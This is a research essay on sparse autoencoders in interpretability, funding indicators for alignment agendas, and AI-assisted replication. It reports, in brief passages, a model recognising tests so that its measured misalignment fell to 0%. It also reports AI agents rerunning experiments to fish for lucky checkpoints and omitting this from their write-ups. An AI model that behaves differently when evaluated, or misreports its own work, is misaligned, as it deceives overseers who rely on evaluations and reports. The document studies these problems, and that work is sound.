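Neuroscientists were using sparse coding to explain cells in the visual cortex by 1996. Its use on language models is recent. LessWrong's index page *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* includes an interim report from December 2022. In 2023 two teams, one at the AI company Anthropic, found features in small models for such things as DNA sequences and legal terminology. Anthropic published its paper in early October, and Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, had posted an open-source replication by 23 October, according to LessWrong. Neuronpedia, a website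 for browsing features, followed in March 2024.

Anthropic (2024) reported in its April update that its interpretability team had 17 people, after hiring ten during 2023. In May, it published an SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. It also briefly offered a version of the chatbot with the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature turned up, which mentioned the bridge in every conversation. The same year, OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models.

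By then the method was a portable package in Fujimura's sense. A student could download an SAE, or train one in about twelve hours on a single GPU, and try to improve a standard metric. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the method's spread to Nanda's charisma and the number of young researchers he mentored.

Paper counts for sparse autoencoders alone are hard to find. For mechanistic interpretability as a whole, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found 3 publications from 2022 in the Scopus database, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024, but Scopus misses most of the field's preprints and posts.

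In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies: 1 from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, up to 12 October. They warn that these figures reflect which studies they selected, not how much the topic grew. The figures do show that people were still publishing on SAEs well after the bad news of 2025.

### Comparisons with simple tools

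The usual competitor to a sparse autoencoder is a linear probe. A probe is a weighted sum of the activations, much like Rosenblatt's trainable unit, and researchers fit it to labelled examples of one concept. It takes little compute, but it can only detect a concept that someone has already thought to label.

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and then tested whether they helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts even when a jailbreak disguises it (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025). The researchers trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous question.

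The linear probe was nearly perfect on the unfamiliar prompts, with an AUC of 0.999. The SAE classifiers did worse, although the team had expected them to do well there because a classifier that uses a few readable concepts should have less opportunity to pick up accidental quirks of its training data. A classifier using one SAE feature could not fit the training data, and one using about twenty did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes that read the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, by 0.04 to 0.05, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

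The SAEs did help the team clean its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. It separated them because only the harmless set contained questions. Removing such flaws probably helped the linear probes too, so the comparison is a little unfair to SAEs. However, another group, Kantamneni and colleagues, found similar flaws without SAEs.

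Smith and colleagues decided to make basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They said their own result would not have justified this by itself, but other groups had also reported disappointing results on probing, steering and making models forget dangerous knowledge. They thought the field had probably over-invested in SAEs, but that SAEs were not useless and some people should continue working on them.

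*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes the two largest of these other comparisons. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and also tried scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data. The SAEs rarely beat ordinary probes. In AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts by Wu and colleagues, four simpler methods detected the concepts better than an SAE did. Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE starts at a disadvantage in any detection task, because its reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activations.

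AxBench also tested steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its answers include a chosen concept. To steer with an SAE, researchers choose a new strength for the concept's feature, multiply the change in strength by the feature's direction, and add the result to the activations. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0. Asking for the concept in the prompt and fine-tuning the model both scored higher than SAE steering.

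AxBench probably understated what SAEs can do. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used post tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, to find the feature that best matched each concept, and chose a steering strength for each feature. Its SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute, but were still behind prompting. The improvement required labelled data, though, and anyone with labelled data can calculate a steering direction without an SAE. In a benchmark on controlling a model's output language, such directions scored 84.5 against 42.3 for an SAE, although the two methods used different layers of the model.

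### Do the usual scores measure anything?

An SAE might score worse than a probe because the task does not suit SAEs. Other studies examined the scores that had made SAEs look good.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, particularly in the larger models, the auto-interpretability scores were about the same for both, although a random copy has learned nothing and its features should be harder to explain. The scores fell to near chance only in a control test on the original trained model, in which the researchers gave each word a new random input code every time it appeared.

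The likely reason is that even a random network passes on information about which word it has just read. Features from the random copies mostly responded to one word or a few, while those from the trained models became less tied to particular words in later layers. SAEs were therefore finding something extra in trained models that the standard score did not capture. Garriga-Alonso reasonably reads the result mainly as a criticism of auto-interpretability, but it still undermines the scores that researchers had offered as evidence for SAEs.

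Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves. They created 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and combined about twenty of them for each example, as the superposition hypothesis describes. They then trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct number of features and the correct average number of active ones. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

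When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while BatchTopK, a close relative, recovered 3. So SAEs can work, but success depends on the design and the settings. In another synthetic experiment, which Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, TopK's recovery fell from 98% to 23% when the number of features it could use per example rose from 20 to 50. Researchers can't tell which setting is right for a real model.

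Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real models while holding one part at random values, or close to them:

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The other parts of the partly random SAEs were still trained, so these SAEs are not pure noise. In one version, each direction could turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. Even so, a score that is nearly the same for these SAEs as for fully trained ones can't show that an SAE has found a model's concepts.

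*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests. Scores on two of its measures got worse as an SAE received more training. At a common setting, one of these measures gave a single SAE an average score of 0.094, but the scores of two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for one run of each to reliably separate them. Chanin then compared four SAEs that differed in one setting, as developers often do. Only 7 of 34 measures distinguished them with confidence, and four of those were basic reconstruction measures. The most reliable of the others was the test based on Kantamneni's 113 tasks.

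Much of the work in 2024 produced new designs that improved reconstruction at a given level of sparsity. Researchers could measure reconstruction precisely, but the synthetic test shows that it is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right features. The measures closer to what people wanted were often too noisy to show whether a small change had helped.

### The defenders' case

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that all of them involve concepts named in advance, and that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. In one of their examples, researchers trained an SAE on news headlines and used its features to suggest what makes people click. In another, Anthropic used a close relative of the SAE to study what a model represents while it adds numbers or writes a poem, and found signs that the model plans ahead.

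Researchers can trace such computations, or circuits, with an imperfect SAE. They keep whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct as a separate error term, then measure how much each feature and the error contribute to an answer. A large contribution from the error suggests that the explanation is incomplete. Even a successful experiment can mislead, because changing a feature may alter the answer through a route that the model does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example of this.

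The distinction between known and unknown concepts fits the published results well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing them. Candidate-gene researchers also narrowed their hypotheses after failed replications, and each narrower version needed a new test. The equivalent test for SAEs would compare them with other ways of generating ideas, such as having a language model read the same texts and suggest patterns. SAE researchers have said it is unclear which is better.

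Others objected to how DeepMind framed its result. They argued that even a perfect SAE might not help a classifier with unfamiliar prompts, because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. If so, the experiment shows that this task did not need interpretability, rather than that SAEs are bad at it. Smith and colleagues partly agreed, writing that they had become less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a probe. Nanda's team had also relied on the wider record, in which SAEs had rarely beaten simple baselines convincingly. If SAEs were a large advance, such successes should have been easier to find.

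Garriga-Alonso is optimistic about SAEs even though they did not help his own research. He thinks finding a model's concepts is the only way to understand it fully, that SAEs are the best attempt so far, and that people have not tried enough ways of training them. This argument supports funding new methods, but it would apply equally to any other method with the same aim.

### DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability

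In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers start with a goal that matters for safety and choose a proxy task, meaning a measurable task on current models that tracks the goal. They should try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail. The team welcomes exploratory work but tries to check after two weeks whether it has led to anything testable.

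Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this subtraction, despite the work that had gone into them.

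According to the same document's account of 2024, the team learned little about SAEs in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper because it was measuring reconstruction. Nanda (2025) adds in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that once the team switched to proxy tasks, it found SAEs good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but worse than simple methods at handling known concepts. Peng and colleagues had proposed the same division.

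Proxy tasks have their own weaknesses. In DeepMind's example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions of lying would pass a benchmark but miss real deception. The approach also favours ideas that produce results soon. A funder who had applied it strictly in the 1970s would probably have rejected work on training hidden units. DeepMind does not ask everybody to adopt it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review by Barez, Wu and colleagues published in November 2026, lists it as one of six orientations in the field, alongside the more ambitious search for complete understanding.

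### What was knowable in mid-2024

On 5 May 2024 the researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. When the paper appeared later that month, he found that it had done the three things he thought likely and none of the seven he thought unlikely. One of the seven was finding and removing a harmful behaviour as well as competing methods could. In *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024), he called the experiments brilliant but complained that they were selected examples with no comparisons to baselines. He also suspected that Anthropic was using the work to make itself look safe.

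Readers raised other problems that could be checked at the time. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warned that naming a feature after the text that activates it most strongly gives a false sense of security, because the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature was usually active on text that had nothing to do with the bridge. Meanwhile, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the UK parliament that recent advances had solved the problem of understanding how AI models work. Two people associated with a similar letter to the US president later admitted that the claim was false. Commenters disagreed about how much Anthropic's publicity was to blame, since its researchers had said plainly that much work remained.

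The main tests needed no new ideas. Linear probes were about a decade old. Anthropic's 2023 paper had compared trained and random networks, and auto-interpretability did distinguish them, but only in a one-layer model. Nobody had yet shown that the result held for large models, though the Pythia models were freely available for checking. Defenders of Anthropic replied to Casper that only the company could test SAEs on its commercial models, while outsiders could run the other experiments. This was fair, and a funder could have paid outsiders to run them.

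An observer in mid-2024 could therefore have known that the enthusiasm went well beyond the evidence, but not how the comparisons would turn out. Even DeepMind's team, which knew SAEs as well as anyone, had expected them to outperform the alternatives on unfamiliar prompts.

### A fad, a tool or a pause

Researchers are still interested in SAEs. Of the 138 studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed, nearly half are from 2026, and 11 of those are mainly about speech or images, so the method is spreading beyond the group that first used it. Barez and colleagues still give SAEs a prominent place, along with descendants such as transcoders, which predict the output of part of a model instead of reconstructing its activations.

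The hope that an SAE would produce a complete list of a model's concepts has fared much worse. The synthetic tests are evidence against it, and DeepMind's team doubts that a single true list exists. The designs may have been at fault, and better ones may succeed, which would make the present decline in enthusiasm temporary. TopK's near-perfect score in the easiest synthetic setting leaves that possible, but no new design has yet been shown to beat simple tools consistently on real models.

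The best-supported reading is that SAEs are an exploratory tool that many people mistook for something bigger. Nanda, who had led much of the work, Peng and colleagues, who set out to defend SAEs, and Lamsiyah and colleagues all agree about when to use them. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend a well-tuned probe for a known target and an SAE when a reusable set of features would help with many questions.

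The value of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for safety is less clear than their usefulness. Only 17 of the 138 studies were mainly about safety or alignment. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) warned against dismissing whole fields, since neural networks were once thought to be a dead end. But he could not name a safety success for interpretability. Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 has since provided one, though it did not need SAEs. Barez and colleagues are still unsure whether current methods can catch failures that ordinary behavioural tests miss.

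One existing experiment comes close to a fair test of SAEs. Researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who did not know the goal to find it. DeepMind counts the result among the successes of SAEs. Repeating the experiment with many models and many teams, and giving SAEs to only half the teams, would show how much SAEs contribute.

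## Early indicators tested against the cases

In mid-2024 a funder could have paid for a fair test of sparse autoencoders, but only after noticing that nobody had run one. A fixed list of questions makes such gaps easier to notice. These seven indicators come from the cases and the studies of how fads spread, and a funder could measure each of them for an alignment agenda:

| Indicator | What to measure | Present if |
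|---|---|---|
| Recent growth | Researchers working on the agenda now, compared with a year ago | It grew faster than the whole field |
| Independent use | Groups that published results with the agenda's methods in the past two years and include no founder, former student or recent co-author of a founder | At least three groups |
| Use as a method | A random sample of 50 papers and posts that cite the agenda | At least 10 use it to study something else |
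| Simple baselines | Results on tasks the funder picked, against the best simple alternative, with equal effort spent on tuning both | It wins on most tasks |
| Independent replication | Outsiders' attempts to repeat the central finding, with at least 80% power to detect an effect half the reported size | Most attempts succeed |
| Improvement with scale | The method's results at three sizes of model or data set | Its lead over the baseline holds or grows |
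| Unsubsidised use | Groups that used the method two years ago and have no grant or job that requires it | At least half still use it |

Nobody has tested these thresholds, and a funder could reasonably choose others, as long as the choice comes before the look at the agenda.

Growth is measured by number of researchers because the paper counts of small agendas are too erratic. Arb Research estimates that the whole field grows about 20% a year, so an agenda that went from 20 researchers to 23 in a year shrank as a share of the field.

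The replication test allows for a smaller effect because the SCORE replications found effects less than half as large as the originals. The sample a study needs rises with the inverse square of the effect size, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many observations. In alignment research the observations are often models, so a finding from two models has a sample size of two.

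People's use of a method is strong evidence for it only if they would notice it failing. DEC could notice when XCON left a part out of an order, because the computer it shipped might not work. A psychologist who added one gene to a study of stress had no such check, because a false positive looked like a discovery.

Some rows won't apply. Agent foundations, for example, produces definitions and proofs, which have no baseline to beat, so a funder should leave the baseline row blank instead of recording a failure.

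### Scores at the time

The scores below use only what an observer could have known at each date. "Untested" means that nobody had published a suitable test.

| Indicator | Expert systems, 1985 | Neural networks, 1970 | Neural networks, 2000 | Candidate genes, 2005 | Cardiac stem cells, 2005 | Sparse autoencoders, mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
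| Independent use | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Use as a method | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Partly |
| Simple baselines | Partly | No | Partly | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Independent replication | Untested | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Improvement with scale | No | No | Partly | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Unsubsidised use | Partly | Partly | Yes | Untested | Untested | Too early |
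| Outcome | Methods lasted, industry shrank | Lasted | Lasted | Main claims failed | Attention collapsed | Undecided |

Several of these ratings are close calls. Neural networks get "partly" for use in 1970 only because engineers were using Widrow's learning rule. Cardiac stem cells get "no" for replication because of the 2004 *Nature* paper, which tested a closely related claim about bone marrow cells.

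Growth has the worst record of the early indicators. It was negative for neural networks both times, and positive for candidate genes and cardiac stem cells, whose main claims later failed. This is partly because these cases became famous by surprising people. Most unfashionable topics stay unfashionable, and very few research communities well past their peak later grow exceptionally.

Independent use and use as a method would both have misled a funder about candidate genes. Groups with no tie to Caspi's team took up the idea quickly, but they also adopted the same small samples and the same freedom to choose among analyses, so their errors had the same causes.

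Neural networks would have failed the baseline test in 1970, since any ordinary program could tell an odd number of dots from an even one and Rosenblatt's perceptron could not. In 2000 they would have nearly tied with the baseline on handwritten digits and lost to it on many smaller data sets. Those results accurately described what networks could do at the time, but a funder wants to know what a method could do after ten more years of work. Improvement with scale has the same weakness as an indicator. In 1970 a bigger perceptron would have been pointless because nobody could train its hidden units.

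A missing baseline comparison is more useful as a warning, particularly for a popular agenda. The simplest baseline for a candidate gene was a gene picked without any theory, and a laboratory in 2005 could have tested twenty of those alongside the favourite. Border's team made a comparison of this kind in 2019 and found that the favourites did no better than other genes. Similar comparisons were missing for sparse autoencoders in mid-2024, and later tests mostly went against them.

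Unsubsidised use was the most encouraging sign for neural networks in both years. But it takes years to appear, so it can't help in judging a young agenda. It also favours whatever companies can sell. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would pass this test easily, but passing is weak evidence that it makes AI systems safer.

Adding up the scores does not reliably separate lasting directions from bandwagons either. With one point for "yes" and half a point for "partly", neural networks get 5 points in 2000 but only 2 in 1970, while candidate genes get 3. Averaging over only the tested indicators is worse, because candidate genes then score 3 out of 4, above neural networks in 2000 at 5 out of 7. An agenda can do well on this average by avoiding tests.

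Suppose the funder drops growth and the two kinds of use and scores only baselines, replication, scale and unsubsidised use, giving no points for untested rows. Neural networks get 3 points in 2000 and 1 in 1970, expert systems get 1, sparse autoencoders get half a point, and candidate genes and cardiac stem cells get none. That order matches what happened, but it is easy to find a rule that fits cases whose outcomes are already known.

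Historians and journalists wrote about these cases because of how they ended, so the cases are not a random sample, and anyone who scores them now also knows the endings. Only five have a settled outcome, and two of those concern the same subject. An indicator that is right half the time by chance would match all five outcomes 1 time in 32. Among seven such indicators, the chance that at least one would match all five is 20%. The sample also omits the most common kind of case, an obscure direction that faded without anyone writing its history.

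### What one indicator is worth

How much an indicator should change a funder's estimate depends on how often it also appears in agendas that fade. Suppose 20 of 100 agendas last, and an indicator is present in 12 of those (60%) and in 24 of the 80 that fade (30%). Then 36 agendas have the indicator and 12 of them last, so seeing it raises the probability that an agenda will last from 20% to 33%. Of the 64 agendas without it, 8 last, so not seeing it lowers the probability to 12.5%.

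The 60% and 30% figures are invented, since nobody has counted how often lasting and fading agendas show any of the seven indicators. Their ratio of two is probably too high for growth and may be too low for a good replication.

The same calculation is quicker in odds. A 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4. The indicator multiplies the odds by 60/30 = 2, which gives 1 to 2. A second indicator of the same strength would bring the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%, and a third to 2 to 1, or 67%.

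Multiplying the indicators' likelihood ratios works only if the indicators are independent among lasting agendas and among fading ones. Growth, independent use and use as a method tend to appear together, because all three follow when a method becomes easy to copy. If every agenda with one of them has the other two, seeing all three leaves the probability that an agenda will last at 33%, the same as seeing one. Multiplying the ratios would wrongly give 67%.

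Replication can be much stronger evidence. Dreber and colleagues estimated that a successful replication raises the probability that a finding is true from 56% to 98%. That multiplies the odds by about 38, which would take more than five independent indicators that each double the odds. But the estimate applies to a single finding, and an agenda can produce true findings that nobody needs.

### Two errors and when to fund in stages

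Backing a fad costs the grant and some years of people's careers. Passing over a lasting direction costs what it would have produced, minus its price. Let *p* be the probability that the agenda lasts, *C* the cost of funding it fully, and *V* the value of its results to safety if it lasts, in the same units. Funding it fully is worthwhile when

*pV* > *C*.

At *p* = 20%, the results must be worth more than five times the cost. At 33%, three times is enough.

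If somebody else would fund the agenda anyway with probability *q*, the condition becomes *p*(1 − *q*)*V* > *C*. With *q* at 50%, the results of an agenda with *p* at 20% have to be worth more than ten times the cost. *q* is high for a small funder in a crowded area but often low for Coefficient Giving, so Coefficient Giving should accept a lower *p*.

A funder can also pay a small sum *s* for a pilot and give the full grant only if the pilot succeeds. Suppose it succeeds with probability *a* for an agenda that would last and *b* for one that would fade. The expected gains are:

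- no grant: 0
- one large grant: *p*(*V* − *C*) − (1 − *p*)*C*
- staged grant: *pa*(*V* − *C*) − (1 − *p*)*bC* − *s*.

Subtracting the second line from the third shows that staging beats the large grant when

(1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*C* > *p*(1 − *a*)(*V* − *C*) + *s*.

The left side is the money the pilot saves on fads. The right side is what the funder loses when a lasting agenda fails its pilot, plus the cost of the pilot. Staging is better than making no grant when the expected gain from staging is positive.

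Take a full cost of $10 million, a pilot that costs $0.5 million and a 20% chance that the agenda lasts. The best choice then depends on the value of success and on how well the pilot separates the two kinds of agenda:

| Pilot | Fund nothing if *V* is | Stage if *V* is | Fund fully at once if *V* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (*a* = 60%, *b* = 30%) | below $34 million | $34–74 million | above $74 million |
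| Sharp (*a* = 90%, *b* = 20%) | below $22 million | $22–305 million | above $305 million |

If success is worth $60 million, the large grant has an expected gain of $2 million, the weak pilot $3.1 million and the sharp one $6.9 million. Most of the advantage comes from the quality of the test, so a funder gains more by choosing a pilot that the agenda could fail, such as a comparison with a simple baseline, than by making the pilot cheaper. A pilot that succeeds equally often for both kinds of agenda is not the best choice at any price.

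Delay can make a pilot a worse choice than a large grant, because results about today's models may matter less in two years and safety research has to be ready before the systems it is meant for. In the $60 million example, this happens to the weak pilot if waiting destroys more than about 15% of the value. Staged funding is also harder on researchers, who can't easily hire someone or move to another city for a six-month grant.

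The formula assumes that a lasting agenda usually passes its pilot, but some would fail. Kitcher's example of a method that needs a critical mass of researchers would fail any small pilot. So would research on training hidden units in 1970, which needed an idea nobody had yet applied to networks. A funder can make failure less damaging to such work by continuing to pay two or three people after a bad pilot. This keeps the method under test, which Zollman's model supports.

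### When researchers aim at the indicators

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. If funders reward independent use of a method, its founders will encourage friendly groups to publish with it. Suppose the share of fading agendas that show independent use rises from 30% to 50%, while the share of lasting ones stays at 60%. Seeing independent use then raises a 20% prior that an agenda will last to only 23%. If fading agendas show it as often as lasting ones, it doesn't help tell them apart.

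This can happen without dishonesty, as it did when sparse autoencoder developers competed on reconstruction scores.

AI speeds up the decay by making papers easier to produce. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions a year in 2025 and 2026. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that submissions rose by half at SODA and by two-thirds at ITCS, and that ICLR, the machine-learning conference, went from 12,000 to 20,000 and then 60,000 in two years. STOC's committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027 and limited each author to five papers, but the public list has 1,665. If every paper gets three reviews, the 99 committee members will each have to organise about 50, compared with 24 for 800 papers.

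Publication share corrects for this only if paper counts inflate at the same rate in every topic. Suppose the total number of papers triples, but papers that tweak a standard method and report a standard score increase fivefold because agents can write them easily. A topic made up of such papers would see its share rise by two-thirds with no additional researchers. Agendas with a portable package would gain the most, and these already attract bandwagons.

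The new limits distort counts in other ways. ICLR allows 20 papers per author but only one per "new author", someone who has never published at a major conference in the field. This reduces submissions, but it also makes newcomers harder to see in the record, and independent use often starts with them. A funder can therefore learn little from comparing an agenda's paper count before and after such a rule.

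Other STOC rules are closer to what a funder needs because they test whether someone understands the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Each paper also needs a 20–30 minute video in which a human author explains the ideas, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk alone. A funder could similarly ask a researcher outside the founding group to explain, live, how they used an agenda's method and what result would make them stop. STOC calls its rules experiments and does not yet know whether they work. A fluent speaker could also pass such a test without having contributed much.

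Kretschmer (2026) argues in *On AI Disclosures* that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should require detailed accounts of AI use. If authors reported honestly, anyone counting papers could then separate those that people worked on for months from those that an agent produced in a day.

A more serious problem is that AI-written papers can report false improvements over a baseline. Epoch AI, a research group, gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method that would match a recent human one they had never seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that the better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Both models reran nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up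 mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted its own reruns. Both write-ups also made old techniques look new.

If a method has no effect and its developer compares the best of ten runs with a single baseline run, the method will win by luck 10 times out of 11. A funder should therefore ask how many runs each side had, and make sure the baseline gets the same number. People reported only their best runs long before AI agents did, but an agent can rerun an experiment all night, and readers can't see the runs that a write-up omits.

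Epoch's test covered only one task. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that probably knew the human method from its training data, got the highest score. It built on that method without mentioning it. As models improve, more of the gains they report will be real, but that alone won't make their write-ups candid.

Automated reviewers do not yet solve the problem. *MLReplicate* (2026) assessed papers written by autonomous research systems and found that neither the tokens nor the money spent on a paper predicted its quality. An automated review accepted 10 of the 45 papers. According to *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 59% of the human reviews of those ten identified fabricated or unsupported claims. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) argues more generally that the capacity to produce papers and the capacity to evaluate them need not grow together.

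Kirgis and colleagues (2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both papers, partly because the agents misjudged what was worth publishing. If that pattern is typical, agent-written papers will be well executed but address poorly chosen questions, and counting papers or checking their code would not reveal this weakness.

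### Cheaper replication

AI also makes checking faster and less expensive, and there is now a fair amount of evidence about how much. An earlier project that set out to repeat 193 cancer-biology experiments spent an average of $52,574 and 197 weeks on each paper, according to *The second half of harness design* (2026).

Reanalysis has become the cheapest kind of check. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had one AI agent list the defensible choices in a published analysis, such as which controls to include. A second agent removed invalid choices before anyone saw a result, a third ran every remaining combination, and a fourth reviewed the code. They applied this to ten studies from a leading management journal, and each reanalysis took hours and cost tens of dollars. The agents reproduced the original estimates in all ten, but in five, the paper's own data did not support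 an explicit claim that its result was robust.

For candidate genes, such a check could have shown how much a result depended on the researchers' choice of analysis, but not that the finding was false. Rerunning Caspi's analysis on the same data gives the same result, so testing the finding requires a new sample of people. Alignment researchers can often use another language model that anyone can download as their new sample. Commercial models are an exception because outsiders can't see their internal activity.

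Agents can often rebuild an analysis from a description. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, gave agents the data and a summary of the methods from 48 social-science papers, but not the code or the results. For the best three agents, 85% to 91% of the coefficients had the same sign as the originals. Other researchers had already confirmed that all 48 papers were reproducible, so the errors came from vague descriptions or, less often, from the agents.

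Machine-learning papers are harder to reproduce. Salunkhe and colleagues picked one central result from each of 100 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading conference, and set a computing budget for each. The best agent for each group of papers reproduced 41% of the results when code, data and trained models were available, 27% when it had to train the model itself, and 15% when it had to write the code. The four agents were mostly small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones would probably do better. Failed attempts used only 29% of their budgets on average, so the agents usually gave up early.

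A failed reproduction by such an agent is therefore weak evidence against a paper. Suppose 80% of results are sound, and an agent reproduces half of the sound ones and none of the others. One failed attempt lowers the probability that a result is sound from 80% to 67%, and a second independent failure lowers it to 50%. A successful reproduction is much stronger evidence that a result is sound, as long as someone checks that the agent ran the experiment and didn't copy the number from the paper.

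Agents are not very independent of one another, either. In an earlier study, Gao and Xiao had 150 agents test the same six hypotheses on the same stock-market data. The agents disagreed much as human teams do, but they tried a narrower range of methods, and agents from the same model family tended to make similar choices. After they saw the five top-rated reports, their answers converged, largely through imitation. In trial runs without strict isolation, some agents found and copied others' results. Ten replications by agents built on one model may provide little more evidence than one, so a funder should use different models and prevent the agents from seeing each other's work.

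In the largest reproduction effort so far, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, held a 19-day event on papers from ICML 2026, another leading machine-learning conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people with coding agents examined 2,226 papers. They fully reproduced 266 (12%), verified at least one claim in 51%, and falsified or contested at least one claim in 23%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so a single attempt can't settle a dispute. Many of the papers that nobody fully reproduced may be sound, since missing files and small-scale tests also prevented full reproduction.

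SAI, co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, examined the 168 ICML papers chosen for talks, the top 0.7% of submissions. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that SAI completed 105 reproductions, of which only 8 confirmed more than 80% of a paper's claims. The median full reproduction cost about $8,900, and 17 cost more than $100,000. The common problems were code that wouldn't run, missing files, vague instructions and results that didn't match the paper's.

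At the median price, reproducing the five results an agenda most depends on would cost about $45,000, less than half a percent of a $10 million grant. Under the staging formula, a sharp pilot is therefore affordable for almost any agenda whose experiments run on a computer. Checking the code costs even less. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent compare 100 papers with their published code. The agent could trace every result it checked to code in only 8 of the papers. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of the problems the agent reported and judged 1.7% of those reports wrong.

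The agents are also getting better at replicating research. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to direct a much larger coding model in recreating figures from papers. By their automated judge, it did better than two leading models on 60% of the tasks from scientific fields outside its training. Each attempt had only an hour and part of one GPU, so many scaled down the original experiment, which left less power to confirm a small effect.

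Savings in human time are less certain. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) estimates that AI reduced the effort of reproducing computing experiments four- to sixfold, for about $34 in model fees. The researchers compared the work with their memory of similar past projects and warn that this probably isn't a reliable measure of the speed-up.

Someone still has to decide whether the paper or the agent caused each failure, and researchers get little credit for doing so. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, now an official track at NeurIPS, accepted 16 papers this year (*MLRC 2026*, 2026).
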